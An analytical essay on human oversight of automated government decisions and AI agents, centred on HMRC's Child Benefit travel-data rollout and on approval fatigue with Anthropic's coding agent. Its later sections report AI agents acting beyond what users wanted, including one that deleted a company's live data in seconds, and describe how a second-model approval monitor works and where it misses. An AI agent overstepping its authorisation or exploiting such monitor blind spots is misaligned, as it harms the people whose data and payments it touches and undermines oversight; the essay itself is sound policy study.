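Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms and to blame the overseer when something fails, because a person appears to be in charge. Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to review that evidence.

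The EU's data protection supervisor similarly warns that adding a person to the process is not in itself a safeguard (EDPS, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes one of its examples, in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but often could not use it because of heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. Explanations of the system's output would not necessarily have helped, since they can make people rely on a system more.

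Green's criticism applies quite well to Canada's level III, which relies heavily on the requirement for a human decision. The criticism is a reason to demand evidence about the approvers, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the requirement. Even on a pessimistic reading of the Michigan figures, some officials probably stopped some false accusations. To gather that evidence, the benefits office could plant known errors among the agent's proposals, mostly in the difficult cases, and publish how many the caseworkers caught.

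Anthropic has a more practical objection to requiring approval for every action. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, the company argues that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it matters more whether people can monitor an agent and step in. The company found that experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer steps individually but interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it.

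Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules. Its evidence also comes largely from programmers, who see the results of a mistake on their own screens. In a benefits office, the claimant sees the results and has no way to stop the agent. Still, the arithmetic supports Anthropic's position. If the office's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and a caseworker spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 417 hours, a full day's work for about 55 people. If 400 of those calls are irreversible, spending five minutes on each takes 33 hours, leaves time to read the case, and reduces the risk of approval fatigue.

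How many approvals an office avoids depends on the work its agent does. Waghmare and Sufi's classes eliminated no approvals in their recorded runs. An office would avoid many if its agent mostly read and drafted, but very few if the agent mostly sent letters, unless those letters used fixed wording.

Approval cannot replace reversibility, audit trails, manual fallback or a kill switch. It gives the office no way to reverse the 29 errors that the approver missed. The record of an approval proves that somebody clicked, but not what they looked at. A caseworker who has only judged an agent's proposals may not be able to decide a case without one. Refusing one suspension doesn't stop the agent from proposing the next.

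### What the law requires

European law contains two different ideas of human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", as requiring a person in the decision-making process. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight, where a person watches a system that may be making the decisions and corrects it when necessary.

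The AI Act treats systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and whoever uses them must keep the logs for at least six months. Overseers must be able to override or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act thus requires an audit trail and a form of kill switch, but it covers reversibility only partly, because reversing an output doesn't necessarily undo its effects. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't require an office to keep staff who can do the work without the system.

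These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 16 June, the European Parliament voted for a regulation amending the Act (Council of the European Union, 2026), and the duties will now apply to benefits systems and other high-risk uses of this kind from 2 December 2027. For systems already in use before that date, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The main US federal guidance is a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies that use high-impact AI to provide suitable human oversight, a fail-safe where practicable, and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system. The fail-safe may amount to a kill switch, but agencies don't have to sort actions by reversibility or keep a manual process. The memorandum doesn't cover state agencies, such as the one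 that ran MiDAS.

Singapore's framework for agents, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, fits the four properties better. It treats reversibility as a factor in an agent's risk and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends monitoring agents and having a way to take a faulty one offline. However, organisations don't have to follow the framework.

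In Australia, the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and outside experts could examine the rules in the software. The commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. The government began consulting on the framework in November 2024. A month earlier, it had replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals with one that has a special panel for cases that raise wider issues. This makes a ruling against a whole method more likely to affect people other than the one who appealed.

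From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require privacy policies to include key details of how an organisation uses automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). A Robodebt recipient might have learned from such a policy that a computer was involved, but she would still have had to find the payslips. The government's own AI standard goes further for agents because it covers rollback and kill switches, but it is administrative, and a claimant can't sue a department merely for ignoring it.

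## How the properties weaken as a system grows

An office usually decides how much autonomy to give its agent while the agent handles few cases, often during a pilot. At 50 cases a week, experienced staff can check each one and phone anybody who complains. If the office later gives the agent 5,000 cases a week, staff may fall behind even if the software stays the same. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had this problem in 2025, when it tried to find people still receiving Child Benefit after moving abroad.

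### The Child Benefit pilot

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so a family that leaves without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC arranged for the Home Office to compare claimants with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. The Home Office warned that these records, which include people who booked a flight but never boarded it, could only be a starting point.

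The pilot ran from March to December 2024. The Home Office searched for absences of at least 12 weeks among 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and found 4,262 matches. Experienced compliance staff then looked for signs of a continuing UK job in the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax. This check removed 12% of the matches, and other checks removed a few more. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, immediately stopping their payments and asking them to prove that they lived in the UK.

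HMRC eventually found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury usually expects at least £3.

The other 1,411 families were entitled to the money HMRC had stopped, so nearly two in five suspensions were wrong even with experienced staff and a careful check. (A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* gives HMRC's own lower figure of 933 families.) HMRC still saw the 61% as confirmation that it was right to suspend first and ask afterwards.

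### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC had planned to staff the full programme with people from its tax credits teams, who knew compliance work. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check requires judgement, because a company pension or a job with an international employer can look like ordinary UK work. At a workshop in May 2025, officials decided the check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped.

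The same workshop approved a longer form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC needed more information to apply the rules agreed when Britain left the EU, so the form grew from five pages and 14 questions to 14 pages and 73 questions. Nobody tested it, and HMRC believes most of the claimants received it.

The other change, which nobody at HMRC planned, was that the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same, so the results didn't look unusual. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about an absence that had ended before their child was born.

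HMRC had not appointed a senior official to take responsibility for the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but HMRC did not tell the board about the changes, and the rules did not require HMRC to do so. HMRC told the auditors that staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments, without automated decision-making. The programme could therefore have met a rule that required a person to make each decision, but without the PAYE check, that person had much less evidence with which to question the travel data.

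### From 200 enquiries a week to 5,000

In August and early September 2025, HMRC opened about 200 to 400 enquiries a week. It began to scale up in mid-September and opened 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. The National Audit Office's weekly figures imply that HMRC had closed only about 240 of its first 2,000 enquiries when it started to expand. Some delay was unavoidable because claimants had a month to reply, but the delay meant that HMRC expanded before it could see how the new process was working.

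The travel data was wrong for many people. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other families had flown out and come home by ferry. People from Northern Ireland could fly from Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across the border, and the records would suggest they had never come back. According to a September update by HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout (90%) were eligible.

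Dunton (2026) reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that an HMRC official told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. This explanation isn't very convincing, because a simple breakdown by region would have shown the problem if anything like 90% of those 140 people had been eligible.

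Around mid-October, the growing number of calls from claimants made HMRC realise it had to act. It still opened almost 6,000 new enquiries in the two weeks from 20 October, a quarter of the total. It had measured how many claims were incorrect and how much money it had saved, but had no direct measure of how claimants were affected. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

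The published counts of restored payments differ widely. In November 2025 HMRC told MPs that it had restored more than 3,600, and in January it raised the figure to 17,048. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a March letter in which HMRC lowered the figure.

| Date of the figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
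| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as later revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| March 2026 letter | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026, from the auditors | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The November figure was low mainly because HMRC had only begun to work through the cases. The January figure was wrong, and HMRC attributed its revisions to recording errors, such as counting cases that staff had screened but never opened. The auditors' figure of 14,156 combines 8,829 people whom staff confirmed as eligible with 5,327 whom a later PAYE check cleared, so quoting only the 8,829 leaves out more than a third of the families.

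The best current estimate is that HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 14,400 families, or 61% of the 23,700 whose cases it has closed. The true number could be lower, because HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. It could also be higher, because HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible. Since March the number of people HMRC considers ineligible has fallen by about 300, as claimants have asked it to reconsider.

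To compare the pilot with the rollout, the auditors counted everyone HMRC investigated in each, including those the PAYE check removed. On that basis, 54% were ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to accepting confirmation by phone. The longer search period may also have contributed. The missing PAYE check can't explain the whole fall, because without the people the check cleared, the rate still drops from 61% in the pilot to about 49% in the rollout.

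That check caused only part of the harm. The later version, which was simpler and more generous to claimants, cleared only 5,327 families. If HMRC had run it first, around 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries, as it had in the pilot.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 per ineligible claim. A family with two children receives about £2,340 a year, so the estimate presumably covers several years of payments. HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, and Marks now expects less than the roughly £350 million the government announced. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cites the small sum as a sign that few claimants had a bad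 experience, but people had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything.

### Repairing the process

At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening enquiries and receiving new travel data. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler PAYE check and ran it on every open case. By mid-November, it had automatically restored 5,327 payments and backdated them. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* quotes a letter in which Marks apologised for the way HMRC had expanded the programme.

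A second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC does the PAYE check first, uses records of ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys as well as flights, and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic. At first, a separate team checked the handling of every case.

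| Step | What it restored | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping new enquiries and the supply of data | Kill switch | About 20,800 enquiries were still open at the end of October |
| Automatic reinstatement with back pay | Reversibility | Families had already gone weeks without the money |
| Training staff and letting them accept confirmation by phone | Manual fallback | Some ineligible people may have kept their payments |
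| Rechecking the case records and correcting the published counts | Audit trail | HMRC still could not say how long families had waited on average |
| A month's notice before suspension | Reversibility | People who miss both letters can still lose their payments |
| A limit of 50 new cases a week | Time for staff to use all four properties | Higher volumes remained untested |

The month's notice was probably the most valuable change. Paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants of the first rollout for another month would have cost HMRC about £1.1 million if they had one child each, or £1.8 million if they had two. That is 2% to 3% of the savings it reported, and it could have tried to recover the money afterwards. With notice, eligible families who replied in time would have had to deal with a form but would not have lost any income.

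HMRC doubled the limit to 100 cases a week in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Nearly half of those closed concerned ineligible claimants. At 50 and then 100 cases a week, it would have reached only about 1,400 by the end of June, so it must have sped up considerably during the summer. It has again expanded before most of the results are known, but a backlog does less harm this time because families keep receiving payments for at least the first month.

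### Why safeguards fall behind

Growth can weaken safeguards in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

An office may drop a check because it takes too long, as Robodebt's planners did when they took staff out of the reviews. Time alone doesn't explain why HMRC postponed its PAYE checks. If each check took ten minutes, an assumption for illustration, checking 23,794 cases would have taken about 3,970 hours. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025) records that the government had announced funding for 180 extra counter-fraud staff, who could have done the checks in about 22 hours each. HMRC later handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, which at ten minutes each would have taken about 3,750 hours, nearly as long as the checks.

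HMRC did not have enough skilled people when it needed them. In the peak week, it would have needed about 25 experienced officers working full time on PAYE checks. Using temporary staff instead kept up the number of reviewers but reduced what each one could notice. A benefits office that expands its use of an agent may make the same substitution, and a chart of how many decisions people had approved would not show that reviewers were noticing less.

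Scope can also widen without anyone deciding it should, as when HMRC's search period grew from one year to five. An agent's scope can widen this way when somebody connects another database or grants a permanent permission to avoid being asked repeatedly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

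Correction can fall behind even if the error rate never changes. Suppose the benefits agent makes an error in 1% of its 1,000 daily cases, and two caseworkers can correct ten errors a day between them. If the office doubles the agent's workload, the agent makes 20 errors a day and the backlog grows by ten. After 60 working days, 600 families are waiting, and the next family will wait another 60. The total harm has much more than doubled because each new error now lasts about three months. HMRC had a far greater imbalance in the week beginning 13 October, when it opened 4,599 enquiries and closed only about 300.

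The manual fallback may also weaken. An office can dismiss the people who used to do the work, as Canada did with its pay advisers before Phoenix. Even if it keeps them, the workload can grow beyond what they can handle. The benefits office's ten caseworkers could have done all the agent's work when it handled 200 cases a day, but not once it handles 1,000.

### Approving by habit

Approval fatigue is harder to notice than a missing check, because someone is still approving the requests. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it 750 times, this rose to over 40%. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of the permission requests they received, up from the 93% it gave in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

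If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Planted errors are a better test of attention. Anthropic used one on each of 1,053 paid testers, replacing an ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

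The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer with a live database might be more careful. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people pay less attention as requests repeat. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which are bigger decisions, compared with 3% of its individual requests. That is another reason to ask caseworkers about a few substantial decisions instead of every step.

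Evidence from code review is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same period.

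The agents may have improved, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments points to habit, but better code also needs fewer comments. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. If better code were the whole explanation, approval should have risen more over time, regardless of experience. Even so, reviewers could have learned from experience which agents to trust.

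Anthropic's more favourable interpretation is that experienced users have only changed how they supervise. Its evidence is that these users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

This reading is plausible, and for a programmer whose files have a version history, watching may be a better use of attention than approving. But the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance. And watching works only if there is time to step in. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live data did so within nine seconds, and a benefits caseworker who watches an agent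 send a letter can't stop the letter once it has gone.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic responded by having software do most of the approving. In its auto mode, harmless calls such as reading a file go ahead, and a second AI model checks riskier ones before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass determines whether to block it. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers to its coding agent in August 2026.

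The second model did much better than the human testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic has also published worse results for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

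Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned most of these tests, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss. It suggests that a tired person is a poor safeguard against an obviously destructive command. Anthropic itself advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In a benefits office, this kind of automated approval would miss the most important errors. The second model checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It doesn't receive the tax record the agent read, so it can't check whether £90 is the right payment. If a manager had told the agent to process changes of circumstance, the second model might approve all 400 wrong cuts. The office would still need its automatic date checks and a sample of cases that caseworkers decide by hand.

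### Expanding in stages

The simplest remedy is to reassess the system before each large increase in volume. Canada already requires departments to review and approve updated assessments. After the HMRC affair, the British board that approves data sharing began requiring departments to declare any changes annually. An annual check would have come too late for the first rollout, which opened all its enquiries within three months. The office should reassess whenever it changes the volume, the data, the agent's tools, the order of the checks or the people who carry them out.

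HMRC may soon provide a test. To make up for the lower savings, Marks proposes searching a longer period of travel records again, this time deliberately and with safeguards for children born after an absence. He assures MPs that this will be consistent with the data-sharing agreement, but the unplanned extension in 2025 was also consistent with it, so his assurance is little evidence that families will be safe. Results from a few hundred completed cases from the longer period, broken down by region, would be more useful.

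Completed cases can also determine how fast an office may expand:

Highest daily volume = errors staff can correct per day ÷ highest plausible error rate

Suppose the benefits office checks 150 of the agent's completed cases, chosen at random, and finds no errors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 150, or 2%. If staff can correct ten errors a day, the office should give the agent no more than 500 cases a day. To give it 1,000, the office would need to check 300 cases and find no errors, or double the number of staff making corrections.

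A cap of this kind slows expansion. HMRC never closed many more than 300 enquiries a week before late October, and at that pace the first rollout would have taken about a year and a half, while thousands of ineligible families went on receiving money. But the cap also gives managers a reason to invest in safeguards, because they could expand sooner if they hired people to correct errors or made the errors less harmful. Once HMRC stopped suspending payments at the start, for example, it could tolerate a much longer queue.

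The formula assumes that staff find the errors and that managers know how many errors staff can correct. Fallback drills can test both assumptions. The office might plant 400 wrong payments in a copy of its records and time how long caseworkers take to find and restore them, then switch the agent off in one district for a day and have people do its work. Such a drill might have shown HMRC in advance that it had no data on how long reinstatement took. A planned drill will probably overstate how well the office would cope, since managers can assign their best people to it and one day can't reproduce the strain of a two-week outage.

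An office can also write a rule that automatically reduces the agent's autonomy when something goes wrong. In a simple version used by Anthropic's coding agent, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval if the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program stops.

HMRC had figures that could have triggered a rule like this. Weekly calls rose above 10% of open enquiries in the week beginning 29 September and stayed there. If HMRC had been required to stop after two such weeks, it would have halted on 13 October, before it opened the last 10,200 enquiries, and spared about 6,000 eligible families. A good threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, and one set in advance would sometimes cause a false alarm. A false alarm does little harm when claimants keep being paid during the pause, as they would have been here.

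Officials who have promised savings will be tempted to raise the threshold as the system approaches it, so somebody outside the team should have to approve any change. Once the rule takes effect, sending every action to a caseworker for approval would overload the same people already trying to correct the errors, and after the first 50 requests they would probably catch very few. Cutting the agent back to the last volume at which staff kept up would give them a better chance, and the office could then raise the volume again as cases were completed without errors.
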